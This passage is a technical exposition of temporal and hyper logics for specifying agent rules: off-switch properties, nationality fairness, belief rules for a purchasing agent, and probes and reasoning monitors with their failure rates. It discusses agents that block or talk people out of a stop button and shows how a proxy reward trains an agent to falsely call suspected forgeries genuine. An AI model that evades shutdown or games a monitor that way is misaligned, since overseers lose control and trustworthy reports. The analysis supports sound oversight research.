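A branching-time logic solves the problem, because its quantifiers can range over the ways a run can continue from any point. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give the example that a robot can always reach a certain place, which LTL cannot express but computation tree logic (CTL) can. In CTL, AG means "at every step of every run" and EX means "at the next step of at least one continuation". The office can therefore combine two rules:

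- AG(¬*off* → EX *press*): as long as the agent is on, somebody can press the button at the next step.
- AG(*press* → AX *off*): whenever somebody presses it, the agent is off at the next step, however the run continues.

An agent that locks the door breaks the first rule immediately, even if nobody ever wanted to press the button. This answers the objection that an agent can satisfy the off-switch formula by preventing anyone from pressing the button.

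This requirement doesn't rule out an agent that talks the manager out of pressing the stop button, because the manager could still press it. We could also require that the manager's choice be the same as in a run where the agent says nothing about the matter. But that would also forbid an honest progress report that gives the manager a good reason to let the agent continue. We have to decide separately which influences are acceptable before a comparison of runs can enforce that decision.

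A logic can also include operators specifically for "would have" statements. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) combine linear temporal logic with operators for knowledge and for counterfactuals, following the philosopher David Lewis. In Lewis's account, whether "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true depends on the situations where A happens that are most similar to the actual one. Finkbeiner and Siber translate this combined logic into a logic over several traces and show that a program can decide whether a given system satisfies such a formula.

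### Two copies side by side

Self-composition can turn a rule about two runs of an agent into an ordinary rule about one run of a combined system, in which two copies of the agent run in step. Each state of the combined system is a pair of states, one from each copy, and each proposition appears twice, for example as *grant*₁ and *grant*₂. The part of the HyperLTL formula after the quantifiers is then a plain LTL formula about a single trace.

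Planners can compile that formula like any other. The stronger nationality rule needs two extra fluents, both true at the start:

- *alike* becomes *alike* ∧ (*file*₁ = *file*₂)
- *fair* becomes *fair* ∧ (¬*alike* ∨ *out*₁ = *out*₂), with the new value of *alike*

For the biased agent, the combined run goes as follows:

| Step | Copy 1 (home customer) | Copy 2 (foreign customer) | *alike* | *fair* |
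|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | application arrives | identical application arrives | true | true |
| 1 | agent accepts | agent refuses | true | false |

A tester can now give a planner the final-state goal ¬*fair*. The planner chooses the applications, and a model of the agent determines the responses. Any plan it finds identifies two customers whom the modelled agent treats differently without a permitted reason. If a planner that never misses a solution finds no plan, the modelled agent obeys the rule.

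Comparing several runs greatly increases the number of state combinations to check. A system with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states, and a rule that compares three runs needs a billion triples. In theory, this is manageable for rules that contain only "for all" quantifiers, because a program that may guess can check them with memory logarithmic in the number of states, which implies polynomial time. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype was much slower, however, and they called it "impractical for real-world programs". Finkbeiner describes a later tool, MCHyper, that applies self-composition to hardware circuits.

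Self-composition also requires a model of the agent or a way to rerun it from the same starting state. A tester can give a language-model agent the same application twice, changing only the nationality, provided the agent has no memory of the first run and its payments and emails are simulated.

An agent that behaves randomly may answer the same application differently on two occasions, so one differing pair does not prove that nationality affected the decision. Suppose the agent accepts 90 of 100 identical applications from home customers and 80 of 100 from foreign ones. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points is suggestive but could still be chance. The requirement therefore has to allow for randomness. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling the tool calls of language-model agents, uses such a standard for secrets. If two situations differ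 only in a secret, what leaves the system must not allow an observer to distinguish them beyond a tolerance δ. The paper uses this standard as a yardstick and does not claim that its own method meets it, partly because nobody can list all the situations an agent may meet.

The second is timing. If the agent makes an extra database lookup for one customer, the same decision appears one step later in that run, so a step-by-step comparison shows a difference. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) notes that the traces must be aligned, at least on the events being compared. One way to align them is to let the system wait at any step and compare only versions of the runs in which the visible events happen at the same steps.

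When a real customer's application cannot be run again, a monitor can only compare each new run with the runs it has stored. Finkbeiner describes an algorithm that tracks an automaton state for every combination of traces. After 1,000 runs there are 499,500 pairs, and in most of them the files differ, so the fairness rule, which applies only to matching files, is trivially true. A single bad pair proves a violation, but finding none is weak evidence of fairness if few customers have matching files.

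### For every run, another run

An agent that decides by tossing a coin doesn't favour anyone, but it breaks the nationality rule as written, because two runs with the same file can end differently. A weaker rule tolerates randomness:

∀t₁ ∃t₂: (*abroad*₁ ↔ ¬*abroad*₂) ∧ G(*file*₁ = *file*₂) ∧ G(*grant*₁ ↔ *grant*₂).

Every run must have a counterpart with the opposite nationality, the same file and the same decision. The coin-tossing agent can produce all four traces in the first table, so it passes. The biased agent fails because it never accepts a foreign customer.

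The weaker rule concerns only which runs are possible, so it also allows an agent that accepts 95% of home applications and 5% of otherwise identical foreign ones. Ruling out such an agent requires one of the probabilistic extensions of HyperLTL that Finkbeiner lists.

Blocking some of an agent's actions can also break the rule. Suppose a guard program prevents the coin-tossing agent from refusing home customers or accepting foreign ones. The remaining runs are exactly those of the biased agent. Clarkson and Schneider give the same kind of example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its output reveals nothing for certain about the bit, but a version that always outputs the bit reveals it, even though the original system allowed all of that version's runs. Removing runs can never break a trace property, so blocking tool calls is safe for rules like "no payment before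 approval", but it can break a rule that requires a second run to exist. Rules with only "for all" quantifiers can't be broken this way, because every pair of runs that remains was there before and already satisfied the rule.

Checking "there is another run" is also harder. When two copies of the system run side by side, the second must be steered to match the first, and the right move may depend on what the first does later. One method treats this as a game in which the second player tries to keep its run matched to the first player's. Finkbeiner notes that the second player can lose even though a matching run exists, because it sees only what has happened so far. The planner that had to guess whether the bank would clear or bounce a payment had the same problem. Exact algorithms avoid the guess by working with whole sets of runs, but each switch between "for all" and "there is" can increase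 the computation required exponentially. With one switch, the check is PSPACE-complete in the number of system states.

Checking a finite model against a HyperLTL formula is nevertheless always decidable. Two other questions are not:

- **Can any set of runs satisfy the rules?** An author would ask this to find out whether two rules contradict each other. Finkbeiner and Hahn prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as for LTL, if all quantifiers are of the same kind, and EXPSPACE-complete if "there is" comes before "for all". It is undecidable once a "there is" follows a "for all", because such a formula can force the set of runs to be infinite.
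- **Can a program construct an agent that obeys the rules?** This is undecidable even for formulas with only "for all" quantifiers. Two of them suffice to state that each of several components acts only on what it can see, and constructing such components was already known to be undecidable. If the designer supplies a finite model and the program may only remove some of the agent's options, the problem becomes decidable.

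Because of undecidability, no method can always give an answer, but a method may still give one often. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) presents FOLHyper, which translates HyperLTL formulas into first-order logic so that existing provers can work on them.

### Optimality and training

"Take the shortest route" is also a hyperproperty. Sogokon and colleagues use a robot that has to cross a grid in as few steps as possible. One trace shows whether it arrived, but only a comparison with all the other routes shows whether a shorter one existed. In HyperLTL, the statement that some run finishes no later than any other is

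∃t₁ ∀t₂: (¬*done*₂) U *done*₁.

Planners usually leave this out of the formula and minimise cost instead.

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL formulas to train agents by reinforcement learning. In its main example, a firefighter must put out every fire on a grid and a medic must reach every victim. The two must stay within communication range, and the medic may not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire there. The formula requires that for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic such that the two paths together meet these conditions. The condition on burning cells is a conjunction of formulas such as ¬*f*₂ U *f*₁, which means that the medic stays out of cell *f* until the firefighter is in it.

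Training works in three steps:

1. The method replaces "there is a path of the medic" with a function that gives the medic's path in response to the firefighter's.
2. It turns the remaining formula into a number that measures how nearly the paths satisfy it. For "the distance is less than 3", the number is 3 minus the distance. "Always" takes the lowest value along the run, "eventually" the highest, and "and" the lower of its two parts.
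3. An ordinary learning algorithm uses this number as its reward.

On a 3 × 3 grid, the medic trained with HypRL needed an average of 144 steps to rescue the victims, compared with 787 when the same learning algorithm used hand-designed rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid, the average with HypRL was about 8,060 steps, and the hand-designed rewards did not produce a rescue within 10,000. In a treasure-hunting game, one algorithm collected 0.91 units of treasure per step with HypRL and 0.17 without it.

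The results on safety are mixed. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with a plain learner and with a shield, a program that blocks unsafe moves. Two agents had to reach their goals on four maps without colliding.

| Map | Steps, plain | Steps, shield | Steps, HypRL | Collisions, plain | Collisions, shield | Collisions, HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 17.4 | 7.58 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
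| Pentagon | 36.46 | 75.2 | 11.90 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 11.50 | 12.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 33.46 | 23.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HypRL was fastest on three maps, but on two of them its agents collided at least as often as the plain learner's, within wide margins of error. The formula forbids collisions, but using it as a reward only discourages them, whereas the shield prevents them.

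Hsu and colleagues derived the reward functions from the formulas by hand, and their method assumes that the learner sees the whole environment. The traces in these experiments belong to two agents acting together in one episode, so a single trace of the joint system contains everything the formulas compare. In the nationality rule, the second run never took place, and the experiments don't test whether an agent can learn such a rule through training.

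## Requirements about an agent's beliefs, intentions and reasons

Comparing runs can show what an agent's decisions depend on. Some rules concern what the agent believes, what it intends or why it acts, and these may make no difference to any run. Suppose the office tells the purchasing agent never to pay an invoice that it believes is fraudulent. Let *fraud* mean that the invoice is fraudulent, which is a fact about the world, and let *f* mean that the agent believes it is, which is a fact about the agent. The rule is then

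G(*p* → ¬*f*).

### A formula with a missing value

The formula is well formed, and it is simpler than the approval rule because it only forbids two propositions from being true at the same step. It compiles with one extra fluent, *clean*, which starts true and becomes *clean* ∧ (¬*p* ∨ ¬*f*) at each step. The goal requires *clean* to be true at the end. The table shows a single run for each value of *f*.

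| Event | *clean* if *f* is false | *clean* if *f* is true |
|---|---|---|
| invoice arrives | true | true |
| agent pays | true | false |
| agent reports | true | false |

In a planner's model, *f* has a value because the problem definition lists it as a fluent and specifies which actions change it. For example, an action called examine could make *f* true if the invoice has a false address, and the planner would then avoid paying. A program that monitors a real agent needs the value of *f* when the agent pays, but neither the tool calls nor the bank's records contain it.

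The methods for hidden facts don't help an auditor here. They require a rule to hold whatever the hidden values are, and *p* → ¬*f* holds for both values of *f* only if *p* is false. An auditor using them can therefore be certain that a visible run keeps the rule only if it contains no payments. The auditor could use the register to settle the doubt about the approval email, but no register records what an agent believes.

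The rule may also differ from what the office intended. An agent breaks it by paying a genuine invoice that it believes is forged, but not by paying a forged invoice in good faith. An agent that never looks closely at invoices has no suspicions, so it keeps the rule no matter how many forgeries it pays. The office can prevent this last case with a rule about a visible event, such as G(*p* → O *examined*), where *examined* is true when the agent runs a check on the invoice.

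### Two agents that behave alike

Suppose that two agents, A and B, choose the same actions with the same probabilities in every situation, including when somebody questions them about an invoice. Both pay a certain invoice and say that it looks genuine. A believes this, while B believes that the invoice is fraudulent. No test on visible trajectories can then be right about both:

1. A and B produce the same visible traces with the same probabilities.
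2. The result of the test depends only on the visible traces, so the test gives A and B the same verdict, or the same probability of each verdict.
3. B breaks the rule and A keeps it.
4. The test is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

This applies to a formula over single traces, a HyperLTL formula that compares several traces, and a language model that reads the logs. Comparing two runs exposed the agent that discriminated by nationality because the runs differed, but here there is no visible difference.

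Real evaluations cover only some situations, so agents can seem equivalent much more easily. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses about a model's alignment as behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they give the same probability to every set of data the evaluator could collect. The two hypotheses may still predict different behaviour outside the evaluation. Suppose B behaves differently from A in one situation in 10,000. An evaluator who tries 1,000 situations at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no difference, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. More tests would eventually reveal the difference, but no number of tests could distinguish two agents that behave alike in every situation.

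One objection is that agents that behave alike in every situation cannot have different beliefs, because on some philosophical accounts, to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak in certain ways. On such an account, B believes the same as A, and the rule about beliefs is really a complicated rule about behaviour. The argument is convincing only to people who think a belief is something in the agent's internal state. They have a practical reason to care about that state, because if A and B differ internally, they may behave differently after further training even if they behave alike now.

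The argument applies only to tests on visible trajectories. A test that uses an agent's program or activations could distinguish A from B, provided someone knows which part of the internal state amounts to the belief.

### Agents that keep a list of beliefs

Designers can avoid the difficulty by building an agent that stores its beliefs explicitly, usually following the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes beliefs as the agent's possibly incomplete or incorrect information, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is actively pursuing. Programs in BDI languages such as Jason, GOAL and GWENDOLEN commonly contain sets of beliefs, goals and plans, and carrying out a plan can change the beliefs and goals.

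A purchasing agent of this kind might have two plans:

- when invoice *x* arrives from a supplier who isn't in the register, add *fraudulent*(*x*) to the beliefs;
- when invoice *x* is due and *fraudulent*(*x*) is not among the beliefs, pay *x*.

Here *f* has a definite value at every step, because it is true exactly when *fraudulent*(*x*) is in the list. AJPF, an extension of the Java program verifier Java PathFinder, can check such programs. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) explains that AJPF's property language extends LTL with operators for what an agent believes, what it intends, which action it intends to take, and what is true in its environment. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example property that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. AJPF checks the same code that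 the agent later runs, but does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

Rules about intentions become checkable in the same way. If *i* means "the agent intends to pay", the approval rule could become ¬*i* W *a*, which forbids the agent from even intending to pay before an approval. A monitor for this rule can raise an alarm before any money moves, but it also flags an agent that forms the intention and then drops it, which the office may not want.

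For the purchasing program, AJPF could establish that the agent never pays an invoice while *fraudulent*(*x*) is in its list. Treating this as a result about the agent's beliefs assumes that the list records everything it believes about fraud. If the programmer also kept a suspicion score in another variable, and the agent paid invoices with high scores, the check would still pass. The check can't be applied directly to a language-model agent, which has no such list.

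### Logics of belief and intention, and what grounds them

Logicians have also studied belief and intention without assuming a particular kind of program. In their logics, B φ means that the agent believes φ. A model usually consists of a set of possible states and, for each state, the states compatible with what the agent believes there. B φ is true in a state if φ is true in every state compatible with the agent's beliefs there.

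Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, extends the branching-time logic CTL with operators for belief (B), preference (P) and intention (I). The agent desires something if it prefers it and believes that it is not the case. The conditions that Cao places on the models imply that an agent that intends something also prefers it, believes that it is not yet the case, and believes that it can still come about. The rule "never intend to pay an invoice you believe is fraudulent" becomes

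AG(B *fraud* → ¬I *paid*).

Cao proves that the logic has a sound and complete set of inference rules and is decidable, and gives an algorithm that checks formulas against a model.

The algorithm needs a model that already specifies what the agent believes, prefers and intends in every state. The logic doesn't connect these entries to the variables of a running program. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of some concrete computational model, and considers this essential for any claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems. In a later work with Wiebe van der Hoek, he described possible-worlds models as "generally ungrounded". To check a real agent against a formula about beliefs, someone would first have to extract from the program which states are compatible with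 its beliefs, and it isn't clear how.

Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, raise the further problem of logical omniscience. In a possible-worlds model, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that every invoice with a non-existent address is fraudulent and that this invoice has a non-existent address. In the model it then believes that this invoice is fraudulent, even if its program has not yet drawn that conclusion. If it pays at that moment, the payment violates G(*p* → ¬*f*) in the model, although the agent did not suspect fraud.

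Some researchers reply that interpreted systems, a kind of possible-worlds model, are grounded. An interpreted system describes each state by the values of every agent's variables and the state of the environment. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state of the system where its variables have the same values. The operator K for hidden facts works the same way, but uses what the agent has observed so far instead of its variables. Alechina and Logan object that this credits the agent with far too much knowledge. Suppose that in the model only forged invoices have numbers above 9,000. An agent that holds invoice 9,120 then "knows" that the invoice is forged, although no part of its program looks at invoice numbers. If only one state matches the agent's current variables, and that state has only one successor, the agent even "knows" what will happen next.

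They instead read beliefs off the agent's variables. A designer fixes a translation from the values of certain memory locations to statements about the world. For example, if the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20°C outside. The translation can also map all values above 20 to the single belief that it is warm. It does not depend on whether the statements are true. An agent with two sensors can have contradictory beliefs, and one with a broken sensor may have no belief about the temperature. The method doesn't require a list of beliefs, so it also works for an agent that simply reacts to its surroundings.

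Alechina and Logan reject replacing the operator B with a plain proposition for each belief, because doing so hides how beliefs and goals relate. A general principle such as "an agent cannot have as a goal something it already believes" needs belief and goal operators that can apply to the same statement.

For the purchasing agent, the designer might translate a *risk* variable above 80 into the belief that the invoice is fraudulent. The rule then becomes G(*p* → *risk* ≤ 80), which any monitor with access to the variable can check. But the designer chose the threshold of 80, and the same run might break the rule if the threshold were 60. The method also assumes that someone knows what the variables stand for, as a designer does for a sensor reading. For the billions of numbers inside a language model, somebody has to discover the translation first.

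### Beliefs that come in degrees

An agent that weighs evidence is rarely certain whether *f* is true. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies programs for robots whose actions and sensors are unreliable. Every test in such a program refers to the agent's own degrees of belief, for example "if you are at least 95% sure that the invoice is genuine, pay it". The paper defines a logic for stating temporal properties of these programs and investigates when a computer can decide whether a program has such a property.

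A degree of belief still leaves out how much evidence the agent has. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace the true or false value of each proposition with an opinion, which consists of belief, disbelief, uncertainty and a base rate. The first three add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a statement, *s* pieces against it and a constant *W*, usually 2, the opinion is

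belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

The expected probability is the belief plus the uncertainty times the base rate, which is the probability one would give the statement without any evidence. The table gives the expected probability for different amounts of evidence about an invoice, with a base rate of 0.5.

| Signs of fraud | Signs against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability of fraud |
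|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The first and third rows have the same expected probability, but an agent in the first row should look for evidence, while an agent in the third has already looked. If *f* requires a belief of at least 0.8, none of the four rows meets this threshold. Eight signs of fraud and no evidence against it would be just enough.

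In Subjective LTL, the operators F and G combine opinions from successive steps. The author of a formula chooses how, and this choice, which the formula doesn't show, can determine whether a given sequence of opinions satisfies it. Herd and colleagues tried three ways of combining opinions on artificial data with 80 steps and a belief threshold of 0.8. In one scenario, a vehicle's evidence for an obstacle grew and then declined. F *obstacle* was satisfied with all three methods, but the one that adds up evidence as if each piece were independent reached the threshold last, at step 55. In the other, the vehicle was confident that the situation was safe, apart from one sudden drop. G *safe* held with two of the methods and failed with the third.

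This way of combining evidence suits lasting conditions, such as an obstacle in the road, better than rules about single acts. Under a tolerant setting, many proper payments could outweigh one payment of an invoice that the agent believed to be fraudulent, and G(*p* → ¬*f*) would still count as satisfied. The language has no "until" operator yet, so it cannot express the approval rule as ¬*p* W *a*. It also takes the agent's opinions as given, so it doesn't help when nobody can read them. Herd and colleagues have not yet applied the language to the output of a real system.

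### Probes and stated reasoning

Researchers try to infer a language model's internal state from its activations and its stated reasoning. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word), and stated reasoning is the text many models write before they answer. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the activations to detect, for example, whether the model is about to give a harmful answer. In temporal logic, a probe serves as a labelling function for the internal state. In 2025, researchers reported probes that detect strategic deception and high-stakes conversations.

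*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tested probes on seven reasoning models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each probe used the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

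A probe that read only the activations at the last token averaged 72.0%. One that took the highest value of each internal feature over the whole text averaged 92.5%, and one that averaged over the text reached 91.3%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also asked other language models to predict the outcome from the stated reasoning. Those judges scored between 66% and 88%, depending on the judge and the model it was judging.

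In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the data, the stated reasoning was harmful and the response harmless, or the reverse. A probe would be most useful when a harmful response follows harmless-looking reasoning, but the probes detected only about 40% of these responses at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Suppose that a probe for *f* did equally well on the purchasing agent's payments, and that for one in every 1,000 payments the agent believes the invoice is fraudulent. Among 100,000 payments, the probe would flag 40 of the 100 that break the rule and 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged payments would be actual violations.

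Probes can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. For one model, a probe trained on one collection of prompts scored only 30.7% on another, which is worse than guessing. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a classifier on features of the whole series of the probe's readings, such as trend and volatility. The classifier scored 80.2% on the new collection when trained only on the original one, and 93.3% when trained on the new one.

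These probes predict a property of the final response, which anyone can read. Training a probe for *f* would require examples in which somebody knows what the model believes. In one of their methods, Chrabąszcz and colleagues presented texts with known labels and asked the model whether each was harmful, which worked almost as well as training on the model's own responses. A similar method could train a probe on genuine and forged invoices, but the labels would record *fraud*, not *f*. The two differ whenever the model misjudges an invoice, and identifying those cases requires finding out what the model believes, for instance by asking it. A probe with an excellent score on such data might still respond to signs of forgery in the text that play no part in the model's judgement.

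Reasons are easier to label than beliefs because a tester can define them by comparison. Something was a reason for an answer if the answer would have been different without it. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) applied this definition to a model with 1 billion parameters. They asked it the same question twice, once with an added hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The model counted as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match the hint. The monitors then had to detect this reliance using only the run with the hint.

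Ferreira and colleagues used the correct answer as the hint, because an answer that matched a wrong hint would nearly always have shown that the model had relied on the hint. The models did not rely on hints consistently, so the researchers fine-tuned them to do so. In maths, for example, the version that writes out its reasoning scored 61.9% without hints and 58.7% with them before fine-tuning. Afterwards it scored 59.5% without hints and 98.6% with them.

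The study also included versions of the model that reason in internal states without writing intermediate text. This takes less compute, but leaves a monitor only the answer to read. A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across all versions and both kinds of task, maths and general-knowledge questions. Monitors that read the reasoning could do as well in maths, because when the model had copied its answer from the hint, the written steps often didn't lead to that answer. They did worse on the general-knowledge questions, where many explanations can support the same answer. The monitors' performance also dropped on unfamiliar questions of that type.

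An office could apply the same definition to a rule such as "choose suppliers on price, not because the manager likes one of them". A tester could run the agent with and without the manager's remark about liking a supplier, so the requirement would apply to the two runs together. A monitor in daily use has only one run, and a probe like that of Ferreira and colleagues can only estimate what the agent would have done in the other. Their results come from one small model that they had trained to rely on hints, so the results do not establish how well such monitors detect reasons in large models without that training.

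### False alarms over a long run

A purchasing agent takes many steps in each run, and a monitor may read the probe at every one. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, label the individual steps of agents built on Llama-2-7B, an older open model, in two simulated environments. From each step, they have the agent finish the task several times and use the results to estimate how well it is doing. They then label the step as successful or failing with conformal prediction, a statistical method with a known error rate:

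1. The program gives an oddness score to each of a set of reference steps.
2. It gives the new step a score in the same way.
3. It counts the reference steps whose scores are at least as high, adds 1, and divides by the number of reference steps plus 1. The result is called a p-value.
4. It flags the step as unlike the reference steps if the p-value is below a chosen level ε.

With 199 reference steps, a new step that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/200 = 0.005, so the program flags it if ε is 0.01. If the new step and the reference steps are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε. Kaur and colleagues then trained probes on the labelled steps and found that activations separate successful steps from failing ones well, including on unfamiliar data. The labels come from estimated success at the task, so the probes detect whether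 a run is going well rather than what the agent believes.

The limit on false alarms applies to each step separately, so the errors add up over a run, as they do for any labeller. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

A program that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt 87% of faultless runs of that length. Interrupting fewer than 5% of them requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per step, or one in 3,900. Conformal prediction needs thousands of reference steps to produce p-values that small.

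The independence assumption matters because a probe that misreads a supplier's unusual name will probably do so whenever the name appears. The false alarms will then cluster in fewer runs than if the errors were independent.

G(*p* → ¬*f*) also reduces false alarms, because it uses the value of *f* only at payments and a monitor can ignore the probe at every other step. If the 200 steps include four payments, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. A rule that the agent must never form a certain intention applies at every step, so its monitor has to read the probe throughout the run.

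### A statement in place of the belief

The office could also replace the belief with something visible. Let *s* be true when the agent states that the invoice looks genuine. For a single invoice, the new rule is

G(*p* → O *s*),

which requires the statement to come no later than the payment. The proposition *s* is a proxy label, and it is easy to read from the log. The table compares the proxy rule with the original one.

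| What the agent does | What it believes | Proxy rule G(*p* → O *s*) | Original rule G(*p* → ¬*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "looks genuine", pays | genuine | kept | kept |
| says "looks genuine", pays | fraudulent | kept | broken |
| pays without a word | genuine | broken | kept |
| pays without a word | fraudulent | broken | broken |
| doesn't pay | either | kept | kept |

The first two rows describe agents A and B again. Their visible traces are identical, but the second row is the dangerous one.

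If nobody rewards the agent for following the proxy rule, its statement that the invoice looks genuine may be good evidence of what it believes, since it might have no reason to say something it doesn't believe, but training on the proxy rule gives it a reason. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 5 for completing an order, loses 0.1 for making the statement, and loses 10 for paying without it. Whatever the agent believes, its total is then 4.9 if it makes the statement and pays, −5 if it pays without the statement, and 0 if it refuses to pay. An agent that suspects a forgery therefore gets the most reward by calling the invoice genuine and paying it. Training would favour agents that make the statement before every payment, and the statement would then carry no information about the invoice.

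As with the edited record, raising the penalty has no effect because the agent never incurs it. Any reward that depends only on the visible trace cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the agent's stated reasoning becomes the same kind of proxy.

Some visible labels work better because they depend on the invoice and not on what the agent says. Suppose the office audits 10% of payments and takes 60 from the agent's reward for each forgery it finds. An agent that puts the probability of fraud at 90% expects 4.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = −0.5 from paying, so it refuses. One that puts it at 5% expects 4.9 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 60 = 4.6, so it pays. The agent's estimate now determines what it does, although nobody has read it. This works only if the audits can recognise forgeries and the agent can't predict which payments they will cover. The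 office still doesn't learn what the agent believed, so the method prevents bad payments but can't settle whether a particular payment broke the original rule.

### When the preferred history includes the agent's own reasoning

A rule about internal states can also forbid the reasoning an agent would use to follow it. This difficulty came up in the comments on Steven Byrnes's 2021 post *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, which proposed that an AI should judge its plans partly by whether humans remain in control. Byrnes suggested there that every possible history of the universe could be scored by how corrigible the AI is in it, and that the score could even depend on what is happening inside the AI's algorithm, such as what it is "trying" to do.

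A commenter answered that this leads to a tension, because a complete history includes the AI's reasoning. Suppose the highest-ranked history is one in which the AI runs tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. An AI that simulates many strategies and adopts tit-for-tat because it scores highest is running a larger program that searches through strategies, not tit-for-tat itself, so its history differs from the highest-ranked one.

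Suppose, similarly, that the office wants an agent that never considers committing fraud. Let *weigh* be true when the agent compares what it would gain by paying a forged invoice with what it would lose. The rule is G ¬*weigh*. An agent that chooses its plan by scoring all possible plans must score paying the forged invoice, so it breaks the rule before it chooses anything. A simpler agent that pays listed suppliers and ignores all others keeps the rule. The first agent could rank the second agent's history highest, but it cannot produce that history itself.

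Such an agent also cannot check its own reasoning by simulating all of it. If its reasoning takes *n* computing steps, simulating it step by step takes at least *n* more, and those steps are also part of the reasoning it has to simulate. The agent might still be able to prove something about its program without running it, as model checkers do for simple programs.

The commenter considered getting round the problem by translating the ranking of complete histories into the closest possible ranking of histories from the AI's own point of view, since the exact algorithm probably doesn't matter for the preferences people would realistically write. The commenter thought this would technically work, but that the AI would be imitating a different kind of agent, and would either take on some of that agent's properties or be broken. The translation removes the requirement G ¬*weigh* altogether if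 the AI's point of view covers only its observations and actions, because *weigh* concerns neither.

The problem arises only when the agent uses the formula to choose its reasoning. AJPF can check G ¬*weigh* on a BDI program before it runs, and the check is not part of the agent's history. A monitor with access to the agent's reasoning can evaluate a pure-past formula over the steps so far. The original rule, G(*p* → ¬*f*), causes no difficulty even for an agent that applies it to itself, because it restricts payments and leaves the agent free to reason about them however it likes.

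Herd and colleagues suggest that agents could use Subjective LTL to monitor their own beliefs, for example to avoid acting on readings from a sensor they have reason to distrust. Such a monitor can work step by step on opinions the agent has already formed. It becomes circular only if the formula also covers opinions that the monitor's own verdict produces.
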